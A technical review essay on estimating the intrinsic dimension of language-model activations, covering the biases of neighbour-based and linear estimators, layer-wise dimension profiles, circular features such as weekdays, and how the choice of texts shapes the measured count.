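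In d dimensions, the typical length of a link among n points shrinks as n to the power −1/d. There are n − 1 links, so their total length grows roughly as n to the power 1 − 1/d. With 100 times as many points, the total length stays about the same on a curve, grows 10-fold on a surface, and grows 63-fold in ten dimensions. To estimate d, we draw subsamples of different sizes, plot the logarithm of the total length against the logarithm of n, and measure the slope s. The estimate of d is 1/(1 − s).

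This method uses the links between separate clusters as well as those within them, whereas TwoNN uses only each point's immediate surroundings. This method also becomes imprecise in high dimensions. Increasing the slope from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the estimate from 10 dimensions to 11, but increasing it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the estimate from 50 to 100.

In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) compared four estimators on language-model activations, treating the tokens of each text as a separate cloud. TwoNN agreed least with the others. Persistent-homology dimension agreed best, with correlations above 0.67, so they made it their main measure. But the correlations only show that the estimators rank texts similarly, and they could all be wrong by a similar factor.

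### When the assumptions fail

The neighbour methods assume locally even density, enough points, and little noise.

TwoNN assumes that density is even within each neighbourhood, but density can vary between distant regions because each ratio uses only one neighbourhood. This also protects TwoNN from the massive activations that distort the participation ratio, because a token with such an activation is almost never among the two nearest neighbours of an ordinary token.

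Near-duplicates cause more trouble. Suppose 1,000 texts have an average log ratio of 0.02, which gives an estimate of 50 dimensions. If five pairs are almost identical, each of those ten texts might be 100 times closer to its near-duplicate than to its next neighbour. Each would then add ln 100, or about 4.6, to the sum of the log ratios, and the estimate would drop to 15. Leaving out the largest ratios, as Facco and colleagues do, prevents this. In their test on a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, it raised the estimate from 6 to 22.

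These estimators need more points as the dimension d increases. The distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to the number of points to the power −1/d, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many points. If 5,000 points fill a ball evenly, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about 1.4% of the ball's radius in two dimensions, at least 43% in ten and at least 84% in fifty. In fifty dimensions, a point's neighbourhood is therefore nearly as large as the ball, and much of it lies outside the ball, where there are no points. The number of points within distance r of it then grows more slowly than r to the power d, so the estimate is too low.

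Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, simulated 5,000 points in balls of known dimension, repeating each simulation 20 times. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours did not fix this. Changing the ambient dimension, which for activations is the length of the vector, hardly mattered, so the error comes from the data's own dimension rather than the ambient one. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that GRIDE's estimates are also too low.

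Facco and colleagues reported the opposite for cubes with edges, where TwoNN's estimates were too high. The geometry supports the later papers. In an evenly filled d-dimensional ball or cube, the expected number of points within distance r of a given point grows no faster than r to the power d, so edges can only lower the apparent dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats TwoNN estimates as lower bounds for this reason, which is reasonable only when noise is negligible.

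Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, shows how slowly more data helps. The test case was a simulated molecule whose possible shapes are known to have 24 dimensions. TwoNN gave 7.6 from 100 snapshots of the molecule and 15.6 from 200,000, with no plateau in between. Without noise, Capelli finds that for large samples

estimate ≈ d + C × N^(−2/d),

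where N is the number of points and C depends on the cloud's density and curvature. With d = 24, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many points. Fitting this formula and two versions with extra terms to the estimates gave limits between 23.5 and 25.3, close to the true 24. Capelli warns that TwoNN values from samples of different sizes cannot be compared directly.

Holding the sample size fixed may not be enough to make dimension estimates comparable. Schulte and Rügamer argue that even comparisons between layers of one network are unreliable, because the estimates often rise from one layer to the next even though the true dimension cannot increase.

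The estimate works best when the data has little noise. In Capelli's formula, noise adds a term that grows with the sample size N. As the sample grows, neighbours get so close that noise makes up most of the distance between them, so more data makes the estimate worse.

A language model's activations have no measurement noise in the usual sense, since the same text normally gives the same activation. But Facco and colleagues also count as noise any direction whose variation is too small to matter for the analysis, and incidental differences in wording or punctuation could produce many such directions. Small variations add up across coordinates. If independent noise has a standard deviation of σ in each of D coordinates, it separates two otherwise identical points by about σ√(2D), which is 0.9 when σ = 0.01 and D = 4,096.

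*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on spheres with one to eight dimensions, using 500 points in a 32-dimensional space and noise of 0.05. The estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high. For a circle, the estimate was 18.7 instead of 1. If the circle has a radius of 1, neighbouring points are about 0.013 apart before the noise, which then adds about 0.4 to the distance between them. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore mostly points with similar noise, not points close to it on the circle. The errors exceeded the 50% limit the researchers had set in advance, and they drew no conclusions from their own network's intrinsic dimension.

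Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN also greatly overestimated the dimension of a synthetic curved surface with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.3. A form of local PCA that applies their corrected participation ratio to each neighbourhood recovered the true dimension as the neighbourhoods shrank. Their noise correction combines two recordings of the same inputs so that independent noise averages out. It has no direct equivalent for a language model that gives identical activations both times.

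The two biases can also cancel. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* reports average TwoNN estimates of 9.40, 9.82 and 10.51 for a ten-dimensional sphere with increasing noise. The middle estimate is close to 10 only because the noise offset most of the underestimate.

The paper adds that the dimension of noisy data is partly ill-defined, because noise in every direction makes the data fill the whole ambient space. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the strict dimension of a language model's activations is zero, because texts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the possible activations are separate points that can be listed one by one. An intrinsic dimension for a language model therefore only makes sense at a particular scale.

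### Comparing the estimators

All of these estimators describe the cloud of activations, not the number of directions needed to read a property or control a behaviour.

| Estimator | What it targets | What it ignores | Known bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | Axes with any variance | Size of the variances; curvature | Capped by the number of texts; noise raises it |
| Variance-threshold count | Axes that hold a chosen share of the variance | Curvature; variance beyond the threshold | Too low with few texts |
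| Participation ratio | Axes with large variance | Curvature; most of a long tail | Too low with few texts unless corrected; a few huge values can dominate it |
| Entropy-based effective rank | How evenly the variance is spread over axes | Curvature | Too low with few texts |
| Parallel analysis by shuffling | Components larger than chance | Curvature | Changes when the coordinates are rotated |
| Local PCA | Axes of a small patch | Shape beyond the patch | Capped by the number of neighbours; noise and curvature raise it |
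| TwoNN | Growth in the number of neighbours at the smallest scale | Directions; anything past the second neighbour | Too low in high dimensions; too high with noise |
| Levina–Bickel | The same growth, over k neighbours | Directions; anything past the k-th neighbour | Too low in high dimensions; too high for very small k |
| GRIDE | The same growth, at a chosen scale | Directions; other scales | Too low in high dimensions or large neighbourhoods; too high with noise at small scales |
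| Persistent-homology dimension | Growth in the length of the connecting network | Directions | Unstable with few points; imprecise in high dimensions |

Researchers often take a large gap between the linear and intrinsic dimensions as evidence that the points lie on a curved surface. Pedashenko and colleagues, for example, suggest a linear dimension of about 60 for their texts and an intrinsic dimension of about 10, and conclude that the surface is strongly curved. They estimate the linear dimension indirectly, as the number of axes whose share of the variance correlates best with the intrinsic dimension across texts.

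Underestimation could also produce such a gap without any curvature, since a neighbour-based estimator would give a value well below 60 for a flat 60-dimensional cloud with only a few hundred points. One check is to run the same estimator on a flat random cloud with the same covariance matrix and number of points. If the random cloud also scores about 10, the gap is not evidence of curvature.

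## What do these measures find in transformers?

Neighbour-based estimators typically put the intrinsic dimension of a transformer's activations between about five and a few tens, although the vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The estimate rises over the early layers, peaks, and then falls. Several research groups interpret the peak as the stage where a model shifts from representing a text's words to representing its meaning. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rising estimate can't reflect a rise in intrinsic dimension.

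### The rise and fall across layers

In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues described the pattern in transformers trained on proteins or images. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found it in five language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Joshi and colleagues then looked for it in 28 language models, mostly while the models answered multiple-choice questions.

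| Work | Models | Inputs | Activation recorded | Estimated dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Three protein models | 25,299 proteins | Average over tokens | Peaks of about 20, 25 and 32, then 5–7 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Three image models | 90,000 images | Average over tokens | Peaks of about 25, 28 and 32, then about 22 |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo, Mistral | 20-word excerpts, 10,000 at a time | Last token | On the order of 10 |
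| Joshi and colleagues | 28 open models | Multiple-choice questions and simple arithmetic | Last token | Mostly 5–37 |

In both the protein and the image models, larger models have higher peaks. In four of the five models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the peak starts around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five have a second peak near the end, which is smaller than the first except in OLMo. Halving or doubling the number of neighbours barely changed the curves.

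Joshi and colleagues found a sharp hump in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks but smoother changes in the residual stream, where Cheng and colleagues had seen a clear peak. The inputs may explain the difference. Joshi's multiple-choice prompts share a template and end where the model has to answer with a letter, whereas Cheng's 20-word excerpts come from novels, encyclopedia articles and web pages and can stop mid-sentence.

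### The case for an abstraction phase

Cheng and colleagues call the peak an abstraction phase. When they shuffled the words of the excerpts, the estimate stayed low at every layer, and untrained models had no peak. Excerpts that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so the model had regrouped them. Probes for sentence length became less accurate as the peak began. Probes for whether someone had swapped two adjacent words, or replaced a noun with a random one, reached roughly their best accuracy during the peak, as did classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments.

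The team chose the neighbourhood scale separately for intact and shuffled text, which weakens the shuffling comparison because larger neighbourhoods can lower the estimate. For Llama on novels, the scale was 32 neighbours for intact text and 128 for shuffled text. However, *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) found the same collapse on shuffled text with TwoNN, which always uses the two nearest neighbours.

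The evidence that the peak helps the model is weaker. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, an earlier peak went with better next-word prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the model's average surprisal). So did a higher peak, but that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Five models are too few to separate the effect of the peak from the effects of their other differences.

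The papers also disagree about where meaning appears. In the earlier paper, Valeriani and colleagues found that a protein's family or an image's class was clearest after the peak, once the dimension had fallen. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to methods, and both findings could be right. Valeriani and colleagues checked whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared its label, which works only if the label accounts for much of the distance between activations. A trained probe can use only the relevant directions. Information could therefore become available to a probe at the peak, but account for most of the distance between activations only after the model has discarded other variation.

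Joshi and colleagues propose that the fall in dimension after the peak marks the point where a model commits to an answer. To get an answer from each layer, they fed its residual stream directly into the model's final output step. On science and mathematics questions, accuracy always rose most sharply after the peak, a link they describe as correlational. They also found that the dimension at the last layer was a poor guide to a model's performance, since any correlation with accuracy disappeared once they excluded models that did no better than a baseline.

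### Can a layer raise the dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer start from the fact that a network's layers are *Lipschitz*, which means that each layer can stretch the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Most network components have this property, but standard attention has it only when its inputs are bounded, so they restrict the argument to bounded activations.

A Lipschitz layer can lower the dimension of a cloud of points, for example by flattening a sheet into a line, but it can't raise it. If the layer f has Lipschitz constant L, it moves every point within distance r of x to within Lr of f(x). The share of the new cloud within Lr of f(x) is therefore at least as large as the share of the old cloud within r of x. In a d-dimensional cloud, the share near x shrinks in proportion to r to the power d as r goes to zero. The share near f(x) can't shrink any faster, so the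 new cloud has at most d dimensions there. This holds for any L, because rescaling every radius by the same factor doesn't change the exponent.

Yet when Schulte and Rügamer ran GRIDE on 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia, the estimates rose over the early layers, as others had found. They conclude that the estimators do not track the true dimension, even allowing for a consistent bias.

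The theorem assumes that each layer's cloud is a function of the previous layer's cloud. This is true of a convolutional image network if we record the whole layer, but not of the last token of a text, because attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. Schulte and Rügamer give this dependence as their reason for recording the last token.

A two-token text shows how much this matters. Suppose the first token's vector x varies over a ten-dimensional region, while the second token's vector is always c. The layer adds x to the second vector, so the pair (x, c) becomes (x, c + x). Distances between pairs grow by a factor of √2, so the layer satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and the cloud of pairs has ten dimensions before and after. But the last-token vectors go from a single point to a ten-dimensional cloud.

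So the theorem applies to the cloud we would get by joining the activations of all the tokens into one long vector, not to last-token clouds. The last token's activation is one part of that vector, so the dimension of the last-token cloud can rise from layer to layer as long as it stays below the dimension of the whole. The theorem also does not apply to the averages that Valeriani and colleagues used, because the average at one layer does not determine the average at the next.

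The theorem does apply to the convolutional networks, yet their TwoNN estimates also rise in the early layers, even among images of a single class. An estimate can therefore rise when the dimension does not, and the cause of the rise in language models is still unknown. One could test this directly by concatenating the activations of all the tokens in each text and repeating the estimate. If the estimate still rose, the cause would have to be the estimator or its scale.

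### What a dimension can mean at a finite scale

Texts consist of discrete tokens, so the strict dimension is zero at every layer of a language model. This removes the contradiction that Schulte and Rügamer describe, because the dimension never rises and the theorem holds regardless of what the estimators return. The theorem concerns the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, whereas GRIDE and TwoNN compare neighbours at whatever distances the sample provides.

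At those distances, a Lipschitz map can raise the estimate. For example, if 100 points are scattered over a ribbon one metre long and one millimetre wide, consecutive points are about a centimetre apart, so the ribbon looks like a line. If a layer stretches the width a thousandfold, the points fill a square and the estimate goes from one to two, although the ribbon was always two-dimensional. On this reading, a rise across layers means the model has enlarged differences that were previously too small to affect which texts are neighbours. This is a real change in the activations, and later layers may use it.

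The measured distances fit this picture. Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar absolute amounts. Suppose a text's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, and a layer adds 1 to both. Their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and a dimension estimate based on this ratio alone rises from 10.5 to 20.5. Doubling both distances would have left the estimate unchanged, so simple expansion of the cloud is not enough to raise it. The layer has to add differences that increase the distances to near and far neighbours by similar amounts.

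They also found that the entropy of the variance spectrum (the logarithm of the entropy-based effective rank), a simpler quantity, has almost the same profile. In both language models and image networks, it rises steeply in the early layers and falls in later ones. They therefore suggest that the layer profile reflects how evenly the variance is spread over straight axes. If so, it would provide little information about curved surfaces.

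### Linear and nonlinear counts can move in opposite directions

But the two kinds of count do not always rise and fall together. Lee and colleagues measured both on sentences from an artificial grammar that let them control how freely the words varied. Each category of word, such as jobs, animals or colours, had 50 options. In the freest version, they chose the word for each category independently, which by their count gave 12 degrees of freedom. In the most restricted version, they chose words in fixed groups of four, which left three degrees of freedom. They recorded activations at the last token of 10,000 sentences at a time in nine models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

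The TwoNN estimate was on the order of 10 and did not depend on the length of the activation vector. The linear estimate, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, reached the thousands in the larger models and grew in proportion to the vector's length. Both estimates were higher when the words varied more freely. Shuffling the words of each sentence made the TwoNN estimate fall sharply but raised the linear estimate.

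The team interprets the linear count as a measure of form and the intrinsic dimension as a measure of meaning. To check the first half of this claim, they measured the surface variety of each set of sentences by its compressed file size. The linear count closely followed file size in seven of the nine models, with rank correlations of 0.86 or more, and the two exceptions were small Pythia models. The TwoNN estimate was not significantly correlated with file size in any model. In Pythia, the estimate's collapse on shuffled text appeared after about 1,000 training steps, around the time the models' scores on language tasks began to climb. That suggests the collapse depends on something the models learn.

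But the intrinsic dimension is not a count of the grammar's degrees of freedom. The estimates for the freest and most restricted sentences differed by about 25, although the degrees of freedom differed by only nine. One reason may be that the 50 words available for a single choice can differ from one another in many ways. The neighbourhoods are also very coarse, so even a "local" estimate is based on sentences that differ in most of their content. Among 10,000 sentences from the freest version, the closest match to a given sentence will usually share only three or four of its freely chosen words.

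These results don't refute the entropy explanation. The number of axes needed to reach 99% of the variance depends heavily on the many axes with little variance, whereas the entropy gives more weight to those with a lot, so shuffling could raise the count and lower the entropy. Measuring the entropy on the same shuffled sentences would show whether the neighbour-based estimate simply follows it.

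The gap between 10 and 1,000 could again reflect either curvature or underestimation by TwoNN. It might also arise because different texts lie on different small, nearly flat pieces that together extend along a thousand axes. Of these three explanations, curvature is the easiest to check one concept at a time.

### Weekdays and character counts

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for concepts that need more than one direction. To exclude cases where two simpler features merely appear together, they called a feature *irreducible* only if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts (their example is latitude and longitude) or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two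 values, so the coordinates are not independent, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

To find such features, they used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary directions and examined the activations that each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

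Engels and colleagues note that circular features are still "linear" in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. They are nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

Recent evidence casts doubt on whether the weekday circle has even one intrinsic dimension. Engels and colleagues had reported that the time of day moves the activation towards the previous or the next day, as if the angle varied continuously with time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that named a time and a day. Clock time moved the angle by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the angle about as much as clock time did. Of the variation due to clock time, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the circle.

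They also steered the activation for the day while the model predicted an hour, in sentences such as one about a train leaving on Wednesday. Moving the activation around the circle barely changed the predicted hour, but moving it the same distance along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the circle shifted the prediction by one or two hours.

In another test, Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activation around the circle at a constant speed and measured how the activations in later layers changed. They changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. Activations from tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday formed seven clusters, with none in between. The model therefore seems to represent the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Researchers can draw a smooth one-dimensional curve through seven points, but the activations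 alone give no reason to prefer that curve to seven isolated points.

Haiku's character count has 150 values instead of seven. These values lie along a curve, and the model computes with the curve's shape. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads twist the curve to estimate how far the text is from the edge of the line. The model then arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so that a flat boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't.

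Arranging a model's character counts more closely along an ideal curve does not guarantee better counting. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned to break lines with one fine-tuned to arrange its character counts along an idealised helix. The second model's counts fit the helix better over the range from 20 to 300 characters (an R² of 0.34, against 0.19), but its line-breaking error was larger (7.3 characters, against 4.6).

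Curves like these could explain only part of the gap that Lee and colleagues found. A weekday has one coordinate and takes up two axes, while a character count also has one coordinate and takes up about six. For 10 coordinates to take up 1,000 axes, each would need about a hundred. Underestimation, or a cloud made of many separate pieces, probably explains much of the rest.

### Most directions can affect the output

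A model may use most of its available dimensions even when its activations have a low intrinsic dimension. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates how many directions in the activations affect the output. For each text, let J be the matrix that gives the change in every output score for a small change in the activation. The paper averages JᵀJ over many texts and defines the *causal dimensionality* as the entropy-based effective rank of the result. It can't exceed the length of the activation vector, which is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. For layer 12 of that model on generic text, the estimate is about 1,990, or 86% of the maximum.

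They used sparse autoencoders of seven sizes instead of computing this matrix, which would have taken about 2,300 backward passes through the model for every text. They then counted the features whose estimated effect on the output passed a fixed threshold. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 features to about a million, the number of features that were ever noticeably active grew 15.6-fold, but the number that passed the threshold grew only from 328 to 1,427. Fitting a curve that levels off gave the ceiling of 1,990.

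The precise figure deserves little weight. The curve was fitted to four points, and its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well past the largest possible value. Features also differ from dimensions, since several features can share one direction. In a second series of autoencoders, which let the number of active features vary, the count reached 28,801, more than 12 times the length of the vector. The participation ratio of the effect scores was only about 280. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, the autoencoders' features matched none of them in any of 24 runs.

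The broader conclusion has better support, because *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* used another method and found that models need 70–90% of the residual stream's width to keep their normal performance. This is compatible with an intrinsic dimension of 10, because neighbour-based estimators describe where activations lie, while the matrix J describes how the output would respond to a small change in any direction, including changes that lead to activations no text produces. The average over texts also combines directions that matter for different texts, even if each text depends on only a few.

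Sarkar and Deka illustrate the last point with 56 features that earlier work had linked to subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model. On sentences designed to test agreement, the 5% of features with the largest estimated effects included 55 of the 56. On generic text, the method recovered only 4% of them.

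## How much does the answer depend on the texts chosen?

A dimension count, like Sarkar and Deka's search for agreement features, depends on the texts chosen. It describes the activations that one set of texts produces, and another set can give a very different count for the same model.

### A model with 50 attributes

Suppose a model tracks 50 attributes of a text, such as its length and how formal it is, and gives each attribute its own direction at right angles to the others. The activation for a text is

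h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₅₀v₅₀,

where the v's are the directions and the a's are the text's values for the attributes. If we choose texts that differ in only three attributes, the other 47 terms are the same for every text. Centring removes them, and the cloud has three dimensions. If we choose texts that vary independently in all 50 attributes, the cloud has 50 dimensions, although the model is the same.

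This also happens when the other attributes vary slightly. If three attributes have a variance of 1 and the other 47 have a variance of 0.01, the rank is 50 but the participation ratio is only about 4. Correlations between attributes also lower the count. If every formal text in the set is long and every informal one is short, length and formality vary along a single line and count as one dimension.

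Having too few texts is a separate problem, which caps the count at n − 1 dimensions for n texts. Adding texts raises that cap, but a million texts that vary in only three attributes still give three dimensions. No statistical correction can recover the other 47, because nothing in the data depends on them.

If a model pursued one goal in every text, and its activations represented that goal identically each time, centring would remove that representation along with everything else that stayed constant. The dimension count would then be the same as for a model without the goal.

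### Simple tasks give simple recordings

Neuroscientists ran into this problem with brain recordings. In many experiments, they could describe the activity of hundreds of neurons using far fewer dimensions than neurons. Gao and Ganguli (2015) proposed in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that this was often because the tasks were simple. An animal that repeats a few movements produces a limited number of distinct patterns of activity, however many neurons the experimenters record.

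They call their measure of this number the *neuronal task complexity*. For example, when a monkey reaches in different directions, its average behaviour across repeated trials has two parameters, the direction of the reach and the time since it began. Neural activity changes smoothly with both. If activity patterns stay similar for about 100 milliseconds and over about 90° of direction, a half-second reach spans five such intervals and the full circle spans four such ranges, so there can be roughly 5 × 4 = 20 distinct patterns.

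Gao and Ganguli show mathematically that the dimension of neural recordings can't exceed the task complexity. Recording more neurons does not raise this limit, but a more complex task does. They report that low task complexity explained the low dimension of recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions.

A measured dimension close to the limit mostly reflects the task, while one far below it needs some further explanation, which might involve the brain. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, call the limit generally quite loose. They trained small artificial networks on 20 simple tasks and mostly found intrinsic dimensions between two and four, much lower than the limit. Part of the gap arises because the limit applies to the participation ratio, a linear count, and the networks'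 activity was curved. The limit would be harder to calculate for language models, since texts don't have a short list of smooth parameters like angle and time.

Other experiments changed the stimuli and measured how the number of dimensions changed. In *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016) showed monkeys stripes moving at various angles and counted the dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variance in the neurons' responses. Responses to two angles 30° apart needed 1.62 times as many dimensions as responses to one angle. The ratio would have been 1 if the two angles had used the same dimensions and 2 if they had shared none. The researchers also showed a film of stripes, a natural film and a film of random noise. The pixels of these films needed 24, 64 and 459 dimensions respectively, and the number of dimensions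 in the neural responses followed the same order in both monkeys.

Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. With 2,800 natural images, about 1,200 axes accounted for 95% of the variance. With 32 images, about 28 axes did, but 32 images can't give more than 31, so most of that drop comes from the number of images. Comparing 32 natural images with 32 simple striped patterns avoids this problem, but the result depends on the estimator. The team's own estimator gave about 20 dimensions for the natural images and 12 for the stripes, whereas TwoNN, another estimator, gave 13 and 17.

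The variance spectrum is better evidence that the kind of image matters. In the original analysis of these recordings, the variance along the n-th axis fell roughly as 1/n for natural images, and more steeply for image sets that themselves had fewer dimensions. In a 1/n spectrum, axes 101 to 1,000 together hold about as much variance as axes 11 to 100, so the number of axes needed to reach a fixed share of the variance keeps growing as the experimenters add images.

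The shape of the spectrum is more stable than the count. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar law in macaques, and the law still appeared when the researchers used only a fraction of the images. But the exact shape is hard to establish from noisy recordings, and *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* has since re-examined it in mice with new statistical tools.

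### Nouns and prepositions

The most careful test of this kind for language models is by Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They cut Wikipedia passages off at a noun or a preposition and recorded the activation at that final word in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. With 10,000 passages for each class, nouns had a substantially higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. This could mean that nouns have a richer representation because their meanings are more varied.

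But the noun passages ended in more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition passages in only about 43. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 25 words in each class and 400 passages per word, and matched how common the words were, the prepositions had the higher dimension instead.

To find out why, they varied the number of different final words and kept everything else as constant as they could. They built eleven sets of 10,000 passages, each ending in a noun. The first set used one noun 10,000 times, the last used 10,000 nouns once each, and the others fell in between. Each passage contained three full sentences and part of a fourth, so the context before the noun always differed, even in the set with a single noun. They estimated the dimension with GRIDE at six neighbourhood scales for Qwen3-8B and seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

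The sets split into a group with few nouns, which had low estimates at all layers, and a group with many nouns, which had high ones. Using more nouns lowered the estimate within the first group and raised it by diminishing amounts within the second.

### Where the switch happens

Activations for the same word in different contexts are usually closer to each other than to activations for other words, so each noun forms its own small cluster. If N passages are split evenly among n different nouns, each noun has m = N/n passages, and each passage has m − 1 others that end in the same noun.

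GRIDE compares the distances to two neighbours, the k-th and the k/2-th nearest. If k is less than m, both neighbours can come from the passage's own cluster. The estimate then describes how one word's activation varies with its context, which Osman and colleagues call the *local regime*. If k/2 is at least m, the cluster is too small to supply either neighbour, so both belong to other nouns. The estimate then describes how different nouns are arranged, which is the *global regime*. Between these two regimes, only the nearer neighbour can come from the cluster.

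The switch therefore begins when m = k, at n = N/k nouns, and ends at twice that number. With 10,000 passages and k = 128, it begins at about 78 nouns and ends at about 156.

| Different nouns | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | Regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 400 | same noun | same noun | local |
| 50 | 200 | same noun | same noun | local |
| 100 | 100 | same noun | other noun | mixed |
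| 250 | 40 | other noun | other noun | global |
| 2,500 | 4 | other noun | other noun | global |

The formula has no adjustable parameters and predicts that only the ratio k/m matters. The switch should begin at 625 nouns when k = 16 and at about 20 when k = 512. When the researchers plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales fell on top of each other and rose where predicted, with a little more scatter at the final layer. The switch also came at the predicted point in the other seven models, with the Levina–Bickel estimator, and with sets that mixed nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words.

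They also checked the assumption about clusters by counting how many of each passage's nearest m − 1 neighbours ended in the same word. In the early and middle layers, nearly all did. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the sets with the most varied nouns, still far above chance.

This explains the reversal. In the first comparison, nouns averaged about four passages each and prepositions more than 200. At k = 128, the noun estimate was global and the preposition estimate was mostly local, so the researchers had compared the spread across different nouns with the variation of single prepositions. In the matched comparison, both estimates were local, so the result indicates that a preposition's activation varies in more ways between contexts than a noun's, perhaps because a preposition has less meaning of its own. The matched comparison doesn't show which class has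 the higher dimension in the global regime. One could test that with 25 words per class and only 64 passages per word.

The local estimates also have a bias that Osman and colleagues do not separate from the geometry. They conjecture that estimates fall as the number of nouns rises because each noun then has fewer passages, so the sample covers less of its variation. But with more nouns, the neighbourhood also takes up a larger share of the cluster. At k = 128, the share is about 1% with one noun, a third with 25 nouns, and nearly two thirds with 50. In Denti and colleagues' tests, a larger share alone lowered the estimates.

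Ordinary text mixes the two regimes. If 5% of 10,000 excerpts end in "the", those 500 activations form one large cluster, while many other words appear last in only one or two excerpts. At k = 128, the estimator measures variation among excerpts ending in the same word for some points and differences between words for others. Its single estimate therefore depends on how often each word comes last.

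The mixture can also distort the profile across layers. In the sets at the switch, a second, sharp peak appeared in the late layers, where the clusters loosen and other words enter the neighbourhoods. Osman and colleagues consider this peak an artefact. Cheng and colleagues found a second peak near the end of all five of their models, using excerpts that ended at the twentieth word, whatever it was, so it is worth checking whether their late peaks have the same cause. The main peak in the middle layers is more secure because it appeared in both regimes.

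### Length, wording and genre

The length of the texts also matters. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran TwoNN on six models' activations at the final token of several kinds of English text. Estimates were highest for 100-word excerpts, followed by 18-word sentences with four clauses. They were lowest, and similar to each other, for sentences of 8 words and of about 13 words. The set of 13-word sentences was also smaller than the others and had more varied final words, so length is not the only difference between the sets.

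The same paper avoids these problems by comparing sentences that are almost identical. One set contains sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", and the other replaces "and" with "that", which puts the second clause inside the first but keeps the number of words and the final word the same. In all six models, the estimates for the two sets were similar at first and then separated, usually around the middle-layer peak, after which the nested sentences had higher estimates. So intrinsic dimension can depend on sentence structure, and a matched comparison can detect this even if the absolute numbers are unreliable.

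Pedashenko and colleagues compared genres, but they treated the tokens of each text as a separate cloud of points, so their estimates are not comparable with those for final tokens. The average persistent-homology dimension was 7.5–8 for scientific and technical writing, 8–9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9–10.5 for essays, opinion and stories. The order was nearly the same in all three models. They conclude that scientific text is comparatively simple for modern language models, while fiction needs additional degrees of freedom.

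Their other results suggest that much of this comes from repetition. Estimates were higher for texts with a more varied vocabulary and lower for texts whose sentences reused the same words, and scientific papers often repeat technical terms. The estimates also changed little when the researchers destroyed a text's meaning but preserved its pattern of repetition, although a measure of how complex the meaning is for the model should have changed.

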